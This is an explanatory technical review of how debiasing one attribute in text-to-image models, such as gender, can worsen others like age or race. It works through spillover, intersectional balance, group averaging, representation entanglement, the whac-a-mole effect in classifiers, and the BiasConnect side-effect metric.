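# Side effects of bias mitigation in generative image-text models

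## What does it mean for a bias fix to make another bias worse?

Bias mitigation, or debiasing, in generative image-text models is any change to a model, its training data, its prompts or its sampling that is meant to reduce a social bias in the output. The best-known of these models are text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, which generate images from a written prompt. Their biases can be large. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) generated images for 30 occupations and found that over two-thirds of the people shown for "doctor" and "CEO" had light skin, with dark skin largely absent.

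A developer can try to reduce a skew, for instance by making half of all generated doctors women. But every picture of a doctor also shows an apparent age, a skin tone, a body type and clothes, and the intervention may change those too. Characteristics that can vary between outputs are called attributes (or "bias axes" in some papers). A mitigation's targeted attributes are the ones it aims to change, and all others are untargeted. In their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) note that claims of success often rest on ad hoc metrics that hide damage elsewhere.

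### From prompt to image

Most text-to-image models work by diffusion. In training, an algorithm mixes random noise into captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder, often from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text and an image match, converts the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. Attention layers inside the denoising network connect those numbers to regions of the emerging picture. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.

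At each step the network usually makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(prompt) + w × [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

A larger w ties the picture more closely to the prompt and reduces variety. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) showed that sampler settings can raise or lower a bias without any change to the trained model.

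The prompt "a doctor" leaves gender, age and skin tone open, but a picture of a face has to show some value of each. The network fills the gaps with whatever its training made likely. Developers can intervene at several points:

| Where the mitigation acts | What the developer changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Rebalances the images or rewrites captions before training | Full retraining is often too expensive |
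| Prompt | Adds a descriptor, as in "a female doctor" | Leaves the model's own associations in place |
| Text embedding | Removes or adds a component that corresponds to, say, gender | Associations inside the image network remain |
| Attention layers | Alters how the picture responds to parts of the prompt | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Model weights | Fine-tunes the network, or a small add-on to it | Needs computing power and can degrade quality |
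| Denoising steps | Nudges the half-finished picture towards a chosen group | Slows generation |

A counterfactual prompt is a prompt with one attribute filled in, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor". Among recent methods, *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) shifts the prompt's embedding towards chosen demographic attributes, while *EquiSteer* (2026) works in the cross-attention layers, which link text to image. The rows of the table are less distinct in the newest architectures. *FairFlow* (2026) deals with diffusion transformers that process pieces of text and image jointly, so processing the prompt and generating the image are largely no longer separate steps.

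### Bias as distance from a target

Most of this research measures social bias in generated images as the distance between the mix of people in a batch of images and a target distribution, the mix that the evaluator treats as unbiased. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) uses a simple version, the gap between the share of women and 50%. If 10% of generated engineers are women, the bias is 40 percentage points.

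With more than two groups, an evaluator can average the gaps between each group's share and its target. In *EquiSteer*, the target was 20% for each of five racial categories, but human labellers judged 66–68% of the people in images from two unmitigated models to be white. After mitigation, the white share was about 15%, and the average gap on one of the models, SDXL, fell from 19.2 to 6.3 points. In larger studies, an attribute classifier, a model that labels apparent gender, race or age, does most of the labelling.

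Evaluators disagree about which target to measure bias against. Some want equal shares for every group, while others want shares that match a census or the workforce, which reproduces whatever inequality those figures contain. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of target can affect the result. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without Fair Diffusion, a mitigation that steers the denoising process, on the prompt "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early computer whose six programmers were women. Measured against equal shares, the mitigation cut the mismatch from 0.40 to 0.03, close to a perfect match. Measured against the top Google image results, which show mostly women, the mismatch fell only from 0.69 to 0.32, because the same pictures still had far too many men by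 that standard.

Smith and colleagues found that researchers mostly do not justify the targets they choose, and they warn that a model can hit a 50/50 target and still serve a group badly. The ethics statement of *FairGen* (2025), a method for making a model's output match a chosen distribution, treats the definition of a fair distribution as out of scope because it may depend on the use. Nizam and Davis let the user declare a target and then report how closely the output matches it, because stakeholders may reasonably disagree about the target, as they have over released products.

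Whether a side effect makes another bias worse also depends on the target the evaluator chooses. Suppose that balancing gender lowers the share of old people among generated musicians from 50% to 30%. Age bias worsens by 20 points if the target is equal shares, but improves by 20 points if the target is a population figure of 25%.

### Three outcomes that look alike

Even when a mitigation meets its target, such as making half the generated doctors women, bias can persist or grow in three ways.

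Spillover is a change that a mitigation causes in an attribute it did not target. The change can be for better or worse, and "making another bias worse" refers to the harmful kind. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, give the example of musicians generated by the model Flux, where greater gender diversity came with a more skewed age distribution. In a preliminary study, they mitigated eight attributes one at a time across 26 occupation prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found harm to other attributes in over 29% of cases. To detect spillover, an evaluator measures the untargeted attribute before and after the mitigation, and can subtract one measurement from the other to get a score.

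Balanced attributes with unbalanced combinations are a separate problem, and no single attribute has to get worse for it to arise. Take 100 images, 50 of young women and 50 of old men. Half the people are women and half are old, so each attribute, taken alone, matches an equal-shares target. This is marginal balance. Yet the batch contains no old women at all, and no young men. Joint balance, in which the combinations match their target as well, would require 25 images of each:

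| | Young | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, marginal balance only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Men, marginal balance only | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Women, joint balance | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Men, joint balance | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The totals barely constrain the combinations. If there are x old women, there must be 50 − x young women, 50 − x old men and x young men, and x can be anything from 0 to 50 without changing either total. The number of free quantities grows quickly with the number of attributes. With k two-valued attributes, there are 2^k combinations, and fixing the k separate shares leaves 2^k − 1 − k quantities free, which is one for two attributes, four for three, and 247 for eight.

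*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the general form of this problem for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. In its example, race and gender divide a population evenly and independently, and a classifier gives a positive result only to black men and white women. Men and women each receive positive results 50% of the time, as do black and white people, but black women never do. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts, whether or not anyone intended the result. It also proves that auditing a classifier across a rich family of subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary machine-learning heuristics can often do it in practice. According to the summary in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), standard fairness algorithms frequently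 satisfy constraints on single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes.

Jung and colleagues scored several bias mitigations for image generators by the largest mismatch between the generated images and a balanced reference set. Averaged over a set of professions, Fair Diffusion, which they applied to gender alone, cut the gender score from 1.18 to 0.27, but the score for gender, age and race together fell only from 1.89 to 1.32. This is not evidence of spillover, since the combined score improved too. It also doesn't isolate the problem of the missing old women, because an ordinary skew in age or race left over from the original model also raises the combined score. For the prompt "CEO", however, Unified Concept Editing, another gender-only method, did worse than the unmodified model once the score included race, which shows that something had deteriorated.

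A fix may also leave the bias in place while the test no longer detects it. The classic demonstration concerns word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. An earlier debiasing method measured gender along the direction from "she" to "he" and removed that component from every word that ought to be neutral, which eliminated the bias by that measure. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and used an algorithm to group them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters still matched the words' old gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on some of the debiased words could also predict the old gender association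 of others with about 89% accuracy. Something similar can happen in image generators. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) found natural-sounding prompts that produced 76% men from a debiased model whose output on hand-written prompts was split almost evenly between men and women.

### Amplification compared with what?

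The term bias "amplification" is ambiguous unless researchers state a baseline. A mitigation amplifies a bias if it moves an attribute further from its target than it was in the same model without the mitigation. A model amplifies bias in its training data if its output is more skewed than that data, which can happen without any mitigation. Some studies instead compare output with real-world statistics, but Roos and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot distinguish a model that exaggerates the skew in its data from one that reproduces it.

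Seshadri and colleagues studied how much Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplifies gender bias relative to its training data. They generated 500 images for each pairing of 62 occupations with four prompts. For each occupation, they calculated amplification as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in training images whose captions mention the occupation. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images but 10% in the generated images, an apparent amplification of 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points.

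Much of this came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. Captions often state a person's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job: 68% of the female mechanics in the training data had a caption with an explicit gender word, against 30% of the male ones. The test prompts contained no such words. Among training images of engineers whose captions gave no gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images. Excluding captions with gender words reduced average amplification to 8.66 points. Also selecting the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 4.35, and using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced it to 0.68. The amplification that remained was small but still statistically significant.

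Later work supports a strong role for the training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They found that a linear fit on how often each gender appears with each word predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This does not rule out amplification, because a model could exaggerate every skew in proportion and the relationship would still be linear.

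The mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found can also distort a test of a mitigation. In their images, the prompt "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. If the wording or sampler settings change along with the mitigation, a before-and-after comparison also measures the effects of those changes.

### Removing bias and reallocating it

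A mitigation can fairly be described as removing bias if the targeted attribute moves closer to a target that the evaluator stated in advance, no untargeted attribute or combination of attributes moves further from its own target, and the result holds on prompts and tests that were not used to tune the method. It has reallocated bias if the targeted attribute moves closer to its target while another moves further away, as when women are no longer scarce in generated images of doctors but old people have become scarce. A gap that closes on one test and reappears on another is hidden bias. A racial skew that is the same size before and after a gender mitigation fits none of these descriptions, because the mitigation never addressed it.

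Many results will be mixed. A method that narrows a gender gap by 30 points and widens an age gap by 3 has shifted a little bias from gender to age and removed much more, if the two attributes are weighted equally. How to weight them is a value judgement, as is the choice of target.

Small changes may also be noise. If a model has a 50% chance of depicting a woman in each image, more than a quarter of 100-image batches will contain fewer than 45 or more than 55 women by chance. Smith and colleagues object that most studies measure the distance to an ideal without saying how small it must be to count as success. They want benchmarks to score negative side effects alongside bias reduction, image quality, adherence to the prompt and performance on unfamiliar concepts.

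## Why would balancing one attribute shift another?

Balancing one attribute can shift another in at least three ways. The first is arithmetic. If a model's pictures of one race contain more women than its pictures of another, changing the racial mix changes the overall share of women, even if nothing inside the model is different. The second is entanglement, where the model's internal representations of two attributes overlap, so editing one also changes the other. Researchers have found evidence of both in image generators, but little of it distinguishes between them. The third is the whac-a-mole effect, in which suppressing one misleading cue makes errors from another cue worse. It comes from research on image classifiers, and so far it applies to generators only by analogy.

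### Averaging over groups

The share of women in a batch of images is a weighted mean of the shares within each race:

share of women = sum over races of (share of that race × share of women within it)

The overall share of women in a set of images is the average of their share within each race, weighted by that race's share of the images. Balancing race changes these weights, which can change the overall share of women. That overall share stays the same for every possible racial mix only if women make up the same share of each race.

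Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, a benchmark for text-to-image models, provide figures that show how large the effect could be. They asked SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, for pictures of a "tennis player", first without naming a race and then with each of four races. An attribute classifier recorded the apparent sex of the main person. On a validation set of 1,000 generated images, its labels for sex all agreed with those of human annotators, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the differences:

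| Race in the prompt | Women (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.94 |
| White | 56.28 |
| Black | 40.00 |
| East Asian | 35.31 |
| South Asian | 21.88 |

When the prompt does not mention race, almost exactly half of the people generated are women. If a developer balances race by sending a quarter of requests to each race-specific prompt, the share of women becomes (56.28 + 40.00 + 35.31 + 21.88) / 4 = 38.4%. Measured against equal shares, gender bias grows from 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points. Luo and colleagues do not report the 38.4%, which is calculated from their published table and rests on one prompt and one model, SDXL-Turbo. The result might not hold even for closely related models. SDXL-Turbo is a distilled model, trained to imitate SDXL in fewer steps, and all three distilled versions of SDXL in the benchmark had worse bias scores than SDXL.

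The figures also suggest that the original near-perfect gender balance depended on the racial skew. If the shares in the table also apply when the prompt names no race, and the three other races are equally common, White people would have to make up about 78% of the players for the overall share of women to reach 50.94%. The share of women would also depend on the racial target. With 60% White players and the rest split evenly, it would be about 47%.

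Luo and colleagues treat the skew as specific to South Asian players and write that the other groups "remain balanced", but their table shows 40% women among Black players and 35% among East Asian players. *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the benchmark with the same figures, more accurately called the other cases "more balanced". In both versions, the researchers conjecture that the training data contain too few pictures of South Asian sportswomen. They also warn that methods that add race words to prompts could reduce one bias and increase another.

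A weighted mean always falls within the range of the values being averaged, so in this example no racial mix could bring the share of women below 21.88% or above 56.28%. Balancing one attribute can also improve the balance of another. If a model showed mostly white male engineers, but more women among engineers of other races, balancing race would narrow the gender gap too.

A mitigation may also alter the shares within each race. For any race mitigation, the change in the overall share of women splits exactly into two parts:

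- change from the racial mix = sum over races of (new race share − old race share) × old share of women in that race
- change within races = sum over races of new race share × (new share of women in that race − old share)

Averaging accounts for the change from the racial mix. Whatever else the mitigation does to gender appears as change within races.

### Entanglement

Entanglement is one reason the shares within a group might change. A text-to-image model represents a prompt or a half-finished picture as a long list of numbers, and many mitigations treat an attribute as a direction in the space of such lists. A step along the gender direction makes people in the picture look more masculine or more feminine. If the age direction is not at right angles to the gender direction, the same step also changes their apparent age.

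In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the age direction is (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The reading for an attribute is the representation multiplied by that attribute's direction, coordinate by coordinate, with the results added together. A mitigation that adds (2, 0) to the representation raises the gender reading by 2 and the age reading by 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2, although the developer did not intend to change age. If the age direction were (0, 1), the age reading would stay the same.

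A developer who knows the age direction can compensate for the shift in age. Adding (2, −1.5) instead of (2, 0) still raises the gender reading by 2 but leaves age unchanged, since 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0. However, the step is now 2.5 long instead of 2, and a larger overlap would require a longer step, about 4.6 for an overlap of 0.9 instead of 0.6. A longer step moves the representation further from anything the model would normally produce and leaves more room for changes in attributes that nobody has measured.

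Removing a direction can cause the same problem. *FairImagen* (2025) uses a projection to remove the variation in prompt embeddings that correlates with an attribute such as gender, race or age, and then adds noise to make the output more diverse. In the two-dimensional example, removing the gender component from the representation (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the age reading falls from 2 to 0.8. This shows how a projection could produce such a side effect, but does not establish that FairImagen has one.

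Training data make some overlap between attributes likely. If most of the old people in the captioned pictures are men, features that help the network draw an old person also help it draw a man. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found an example in a diffusion model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by its contribution to apparent gender, age or race. A feature that corresponded to a face turned sideways contributed to both age and gender. They attributed this to the many side poses in pictures of older men.

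The researchers say that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so their method edits the sparse features instead. They compared the two approaches on P2, a diffusion model that generates faces without a prompt, using the same scoring procedure to choose which neurons or features to edit. Editing neurons reduced the distance from an equal gender split from 0.226 to 0.072, and editing features reduced it to 0.002. Editing features also kept the pictures closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.948, compared with 0.860 for neurons. When the researchers raised the share of men from about 30% to 70%, rival methods often altered smiles or eyeglasses as well. This is good evidence that imprecise edits change more of a picture than they need to. However, the similarity score covers the whole image, so it doesn't show whether the mix of ages or races changed.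 Other methods, such as the one in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025), try to avoid entanglement by editing the attention layers.

*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports demographic shifts found by human judges. A mitigation that diversified the ethnicity of generated firefighters also cut the share who looked young from 68.5% to 26.5%, with no change in gender. Diversifying the gender of nurses raised the share who looked elderly from almost zero to 33.5%. The paper counts these shifts as reductions in bias. That may well be right if the target is equal shares for each age group, but a third elderly would be far too many if the target is the actual ages of working nurses.

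The paper attributes the shifts to entanglement in the model's latent space, the numerical space in which it builds the picture. Overall shares before and after mitigation cannot establish that, because averaging could produce the same pattern. The original model may already have drawn firefighters from some ethnic groups as older, in which case showing those groups more often would raise the overall share of older firefighters. For averaging alone to explain the result, young people would have to make up 26.5% or less of at least one ethnic group in the original pictures. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to compare ages within each ethnic group before and after mitigation.

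### The whac-a-mole effect in classifiers

Classifiers allow cleaner experiments on side effects, because every picture has a correct label and researchers can plant misleading cues. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes the label correct, such as the grass around cows when a network uses it to recognise them.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a vehicle on a pasted-in background with another object beside it. A model can use either cue as a shortcut, because in the training pictures the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of vehicle 95% of the time. The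 two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of the training pictures, exactly one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. In the test pictures, neither cue predicts the type of vehicle.

The researchers took accuracy on a mix like the training data as the baseline. They then measured how far accuracy fell when only the background misled, when only the object misled, and when both did. They compared standard training with several mitigations that use labels for the misleading cues. One of these, GroupDRO, divides the training pictures into groups and concentrates on whichever group has the highest error. Its results, as changes in percentage points from each model's own baseline, were:

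| Cues with labels | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

All four methods that Li and colleagues tested in this way narrowed the gap for the labelled cue and widened the gap for the other by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.9. With labels for both cues, all four narrowed both gaps, but baseline accuracy fell from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

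By contrast, accuracy rose on pictures in which both cues mislead, even when the method had labels for only one cue. With GroupDRO, it rose from about 28% to about 40%. A developer would have had to track both this hardest group and the unlabelled cue to see both the improvement and the failure.

Methods that infer the misleading cues from the network's behaviour had similar trouble, which the researchers traced to changes in how closely the network followed each cue early in training. After one pass through the training data, the standard network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One of the methods, JTT, first trains a network briefly and then gives extra weight to the pictures it got wrong. With one pass of brief training, the background gap shrank to 8.1 points but the object gap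 grew to 13.3, while with two passes, the object gap shrank to 5.3 points but the background gap grew to 23.3.

The effects were much smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Classifiers trained on it had learned to associate a watermark in Chinese characters with cardboard boxes, the "carton" class. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures with altered textures to make it rely less on texture, the watermark's effect on accuracy for cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the increase is just three pictures. Training against the watermark widened the background gap only from 5.19 to 5.34 points. The UrbanCars results show that the effect can be large, but that dataset has two strong planted cues, so the results don't establish that large effects are usual.

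### When removing a cue makes a group worse

Li and colleagues left the theory to future work. Alavi (2026) provides a theory for a simple linear classifier in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Each picture has a core feature, which the classifier ought to use, and several shortcuts. Each feature points to the correct label with some probability p above one half, and the features vary independently once the label is fixed, so their evidence adds up. A feature that is right with probability p has a weight, or salience, of log(p / (1 − p)). This weight counts in favour of the correct label when the feature is right and against it when the feature is wrong. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, learns exactly these weights given unlimited data.

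To neutralise a shortcut, a developer edits the training pictures so that it is right only half the time, for instance by giving every bird a random background. Its salience becomes log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, and it drops out of the sum. For any group of pictures in which the core feature is right and the same shortcuts mislead, the rule is:

margin = core + remaining shortcuts that help − remaining shortcuts that mislead

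The classifier is right if the margin is above zero and wrong otherwise. Alavi proves that the same rule also holds for linear classifiers that separate noiseless training data by the widest possible margin. For these classifiers, though, the saliences depend on each feature's size.

Take a core of 1, a shortcut A with a salience of 1.5, and a shortcut B with a salience of 1. In logistic regression, a salience of 1 belongs to a feature that is right about 73% of the time, and 1.5 to one that is right about 82% of the time. The margins are:

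| Pictures in which | No mitigation | B neutralised | A and B neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only A misleads | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Only B misleads | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both mislead | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Before mitigation, the classifier is right when only A misleads it, because B makes up for A and leaves a margin of 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. Neutralising B reduces the margin to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the classifier is now wrong. In general, neutralising a shortcut that was helping a group turns the classifier's answers for that group from right to wrong exactly when the group's margin was above zero but no larger than the shortcut's salience.

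Li and colleagues describe the whac-a-mole effect as greater reliance on the remaining cue. In the logistic version of the theory, however, the weight on A is the same before and after balancing, and a gap can still widen because the classifier has lost a cue that happened to offset A.

Worst-group accuracy, however, never falls as a developer neutralises more shortcuts. Every remaining shortcut misleads in the worst group, so that group's margin is the core minus the sum of the remaining saliences. Neutralising a shortcut removes its positive salience from that sum and raises the margin, here from −1.5 to −0.5, and a group's accuracy never falls when its margin rises.

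This assurance is weaker than it sounds. In the example, the classifier gets the worst group wrong with or without B, but removing B raises the number of groups it gets wrong from one to two. On a test with equal numbers of each group, accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%. The classifier gets every group right only when the core outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, which here requires neutralising both.

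Alavi first checked the rule in simulations with limited data. It gave the correct direction for 99.4% of 19,200 possible changes in group accuracy, and 98.4% of the deteriorations it predicted occurred. This accuracy depended on thorough editing. When only half of the training examples were edited, 35% of the predicted deteriorations occurred, because the classifier kept some weight on the shortcuts.

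Deep networks followed the rule less exactly. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the correct animal 95% of the time. The experiment covered all 16 combinations of neutralised cues and 512 possible changes from neutralising one more. Of these changes, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of the significant ones were in the predicted direction. When the newly neutralised cue had been helping a group in which another cue still misled, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% with no mitigation to 70.9% with all four cues neutralised.

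Neutralising further cues lowered accuracy in a group by 8.5 points, even though every cue that misleads in that group had already been neutralised. The prediction was that this would make no difference. Accuracy fell because the network sometimes misread the animal itself, and the helpful cues had let it classify those pictures correctly anyway.

The damage was smaller with real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark to some of the pictures, so that both background and watermark were correlated with the type of bird. Neutralising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Neutralising the watermark instead raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Neutralising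 both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A new run of UrbanCars also reproduced the original pattern. JTT cut the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. Edits that neutralised both cues left no gap much above 2 points.

### From classifiers to image generators

The theorem does not apply directly to text-to-image models, because it concerns right and wrong answers. A picture of a truck has the same correct label whatever the background, but the prompt "a doctor" has no correct gender or age. A generator is biased when a whole batch of its images departs from a target that the evaluator chooses, and removing misleading cues would not leave a core feature that determines the correct output.

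The interventions differ too. A classifier can stop using a shortcut that a developer has neutralised, but a generator cannot leave out gender, because nearly every face it draws has an apparent gender. Balancing gender instead changes how often each gender appears. The theorem also assumes that the cues are independent given the label, whereas averaging and entanglement both depend on links between attributes. In the tennis pictures, balancing race would not have changed the share of women if that share had been the same for every race.

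Developers would benefit most from a guarantee about the worst group, but the theorem provides none for generators. Jung and colleagues found that for the prompt "CEO", a gender-only method did worse than the unmodified model once the score included race, which suggests that no such guarantee holds in general.

The theory is more relevant to the classifiers that developers use alongside generators. Shi and colleagues, for instance, use a small classifier to decide which features of the diffusion model to edit. If such a classifier judged gender partly by hair length and partly by clothing, correcting its reliance on one could expose errors from the other, and those errors would carry over into the mitigation. CLIP, whose text encoder many generators use, is also susceptible to the effect. When Alavi trained classifiers on CLIP's image encoder with the bird photographs, the average changes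 were all in the direction the theory predicts.

Something similar might still happen inside a generator. A prompt can combine an occupation that the model associates with men and a setting that it associates with women. If a mitigation weakened only the association with the setting, the output could show men more often than before, much as neutralising B exposed the errors from A. This is conjecture, and a direct test would need a generator trained on pictures with planted associations of known strength, the equivalent of UrbanCars for image generation.

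## How are side effects on other attributes measured?

An evaluator has to apply a mitigation before comparing untargeted attributes before and after it. Shukla and colleagues' tool, BiasConnect, estimates the side effects without applying the mitigation. Its main score, Intersectional Sensitivity, runs from −1 to 1. The score is a reasonable guide to where harmful side effects are likely, but the researchers used so few images per prompt that many small scores could be noise. Even a large score can change sign if the target changes.

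### From prompts to a score

BiasConnect starts with a plain prompt, such as "A photo of a nurse", and adds one counterfactual prompt for each value of each attribute. Shukla and colleagues used 26 occupations and eight attributes:

| Attribute | Values in the counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female |
| Age | Young, middle-aged, old |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, Hispanic |
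| Body type | Obese, slim, muscular |
| Environment | Indoors, outdoors |
| Clothing | Formal, informal |
| Emotion | Happy, sad, serious, tired |
| Disability | Fit, blind, with a hearing aid, in a wheelchair |

Each occupation therefore has 26 counterfactual prompts plus the original. The text-to-image model generates 48 images for each of these 27 prompts, for a total of 33,696 images across all occupations.

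MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model, then checks that each image contains a person and labels the image by answering multiple-choice questions, such as whether the person is young, middle-aged or old. For disability, it answers three yes-or-no questions, and the person counts as "fit" if all three answers are no.

BiasConnect simulates bias mitigation on one attribute by pooling equal numbers of images from that attribute's counterfactual prompts. For example, it uses 48 images of male nurses and 48 of female nurses to represent the output of a model that balances gender. It then checks whether the ages, clothes and other attributes in the pooled images are closer to their targets than those in the images from the original prompt.

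It measures closeness by the Wasserstein-1 distance. If the values of an attribute sit at points on a line, this is the smallest average distance that images must move along the line to turn the actual mix, D, into the target mix, T:

W₁(D, T) = minimum, over all ways of matching D to T, of the average |u − v|

Here u is an image's position in the actual mix and v is its position in the target mix. For an attribute with two values, placed at 0 and 1, the distance is the gap between the actual share and the target share. Shukla and colleagues rescale this distance so that 0 means the mix is on target and 1 means it is completely biased. With a target of equal shares, the bias of a two-valued attribute is 2 × |share − 0.5|.

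Intersectional Sensitivity (IS) for the effect of balancing attribute x on attribute y is the distance before minus the distance after:

- before = rescaled W₁ between the mix of y for the original prompt and the target for y
- after = rescaled W₁ between the average mix of y over the counterfactual prompts for x and the target for y
- IS(x → y) = before − after

A positive score means that balancing x brings y closer to its target, and a negative score means that it moves y further away. In the tennis-player example, based on figures from Luo and colleagues, balancing race reduced the share of women from 50.9% to 38.4%. With a 50% target, gender bias rose from 2 × 0.009 = 0.018 to 2 × 0.116 = 0.232, so IS = 0.018 − 0.232 ≈ −0.21.

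### Reading the matrix

Shukla and colleagues arrange the scores in a matrix, with a row for each attribute that the simulated mitigation balances and a column for each attribute where the effect appears. For images of athletes, the entry in the ethnicity row and the gender column is −0.40. Gender has two values, so the gap between the share of women and 50% grew by 0.40 / 2, or 20 percentage points. The researchers attribute the wider gap to South Asian athletes, whom the model mostly depicted as men. Readers can't tell the cause, the starting point or the direction of the change from the score alone. A fall from 50% women to 30% gives −0.40, but so does a fall from 40% to 20% or a rise from 50% to 70%.

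The entry in the gender row and ethnicity column is a separate measurement. It can differ in size or sign because showing equal numbers of male and female athletes is a different intervention from showing equal numbers from each ethnic group.

Entries on the diagonal show the effect on the targeted attribute. If the target is equal shares, the labels are perfect and the model follows its prompts, a diagonal entry equals the original bias, because the simulated mitigation removes all of it. A lower value suggests that the model did not follow some of the counterfactual prompts or that MiniGPT-v2 mislabeled some images. In that case, the other entries in the row measure the side effects of a mitigation that only partly worked.

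A positive score can hide a strong link between attributes. For librarians generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, balancing clothing improved the mix of emotions by 0.31, because informally dressed librarians looked happy and formally dressed ones looked serious. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias Connect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), concluded that diversifying clothing was sufficient to diversify emotion. Emotions did become more balanced overall, but the combinations of clothing and emotion remained poorly balanced, since a librarian's mood largely depended on their clothes. A score that measures one attribute at a time cannot detect this imbalance.

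The Wasserstein distance is also a problem for attributes with more than two values if those values have no natural order. Young, middle-aged and old have one, but the six ethnic categories do not. If the categories were placed on a line in the order of the table, replacing a white person with a Hispanic person would count as five times as large a change as replacing a white person with an African American person. Judging by the published scores, the actual calculation seems to avoid this. Before the researchers introduced the rescaling, the earlier version gave scores of −0.198 for the athletes and 0.115 for the librarians. The later scores are larger by factors of about 2 for gender, which has two values, and 2.7 for emotion, which has four. These factors are consistent with a simpler measure, the average gap between each value's share and its target, divided by the largest possible average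 gap.

### Does the simulation predict real side effects?

Shukla and colleagues compared the simulated scores with the results of actual mitigations. They applied ITI-GEN, a method that uses reference images to learn additions to the prompt, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They balanced one attribute at a time, labelled the new images and recalculated the scores. For each occupation, they correlated the simulated scores with the actual ones. The average correlation was 0.65, with higher values for some occupations, such as 0.91 for musicians. In a doctoral thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, Shukla (2025) specifies that these are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line. A correlation of 0.65 means the simulated scores account for about 42% of the variation in the actual scores.

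The earlier version of the paper reported an average correlation of 0.70, but only for pairs of attributes that passed a strict statistical test. The correlations ranged from 0.40 for pharmacists to 0.997 for nurses, and the figure for nurses is based on only five pairs.

Part of the correlation is built in, because the predicted and actual scores both start from the same "before" distance. When that distance is large, both scores tend to be high. If the original bias, the bias after simulation and the bias after real mitigation all varied independently and by the same amount, the two scores would still have a correlation of 0.5, even though the simulation had predicted nothing. A stricter test would be to check whether the simulation predicts side effects better than the original bias alone does.

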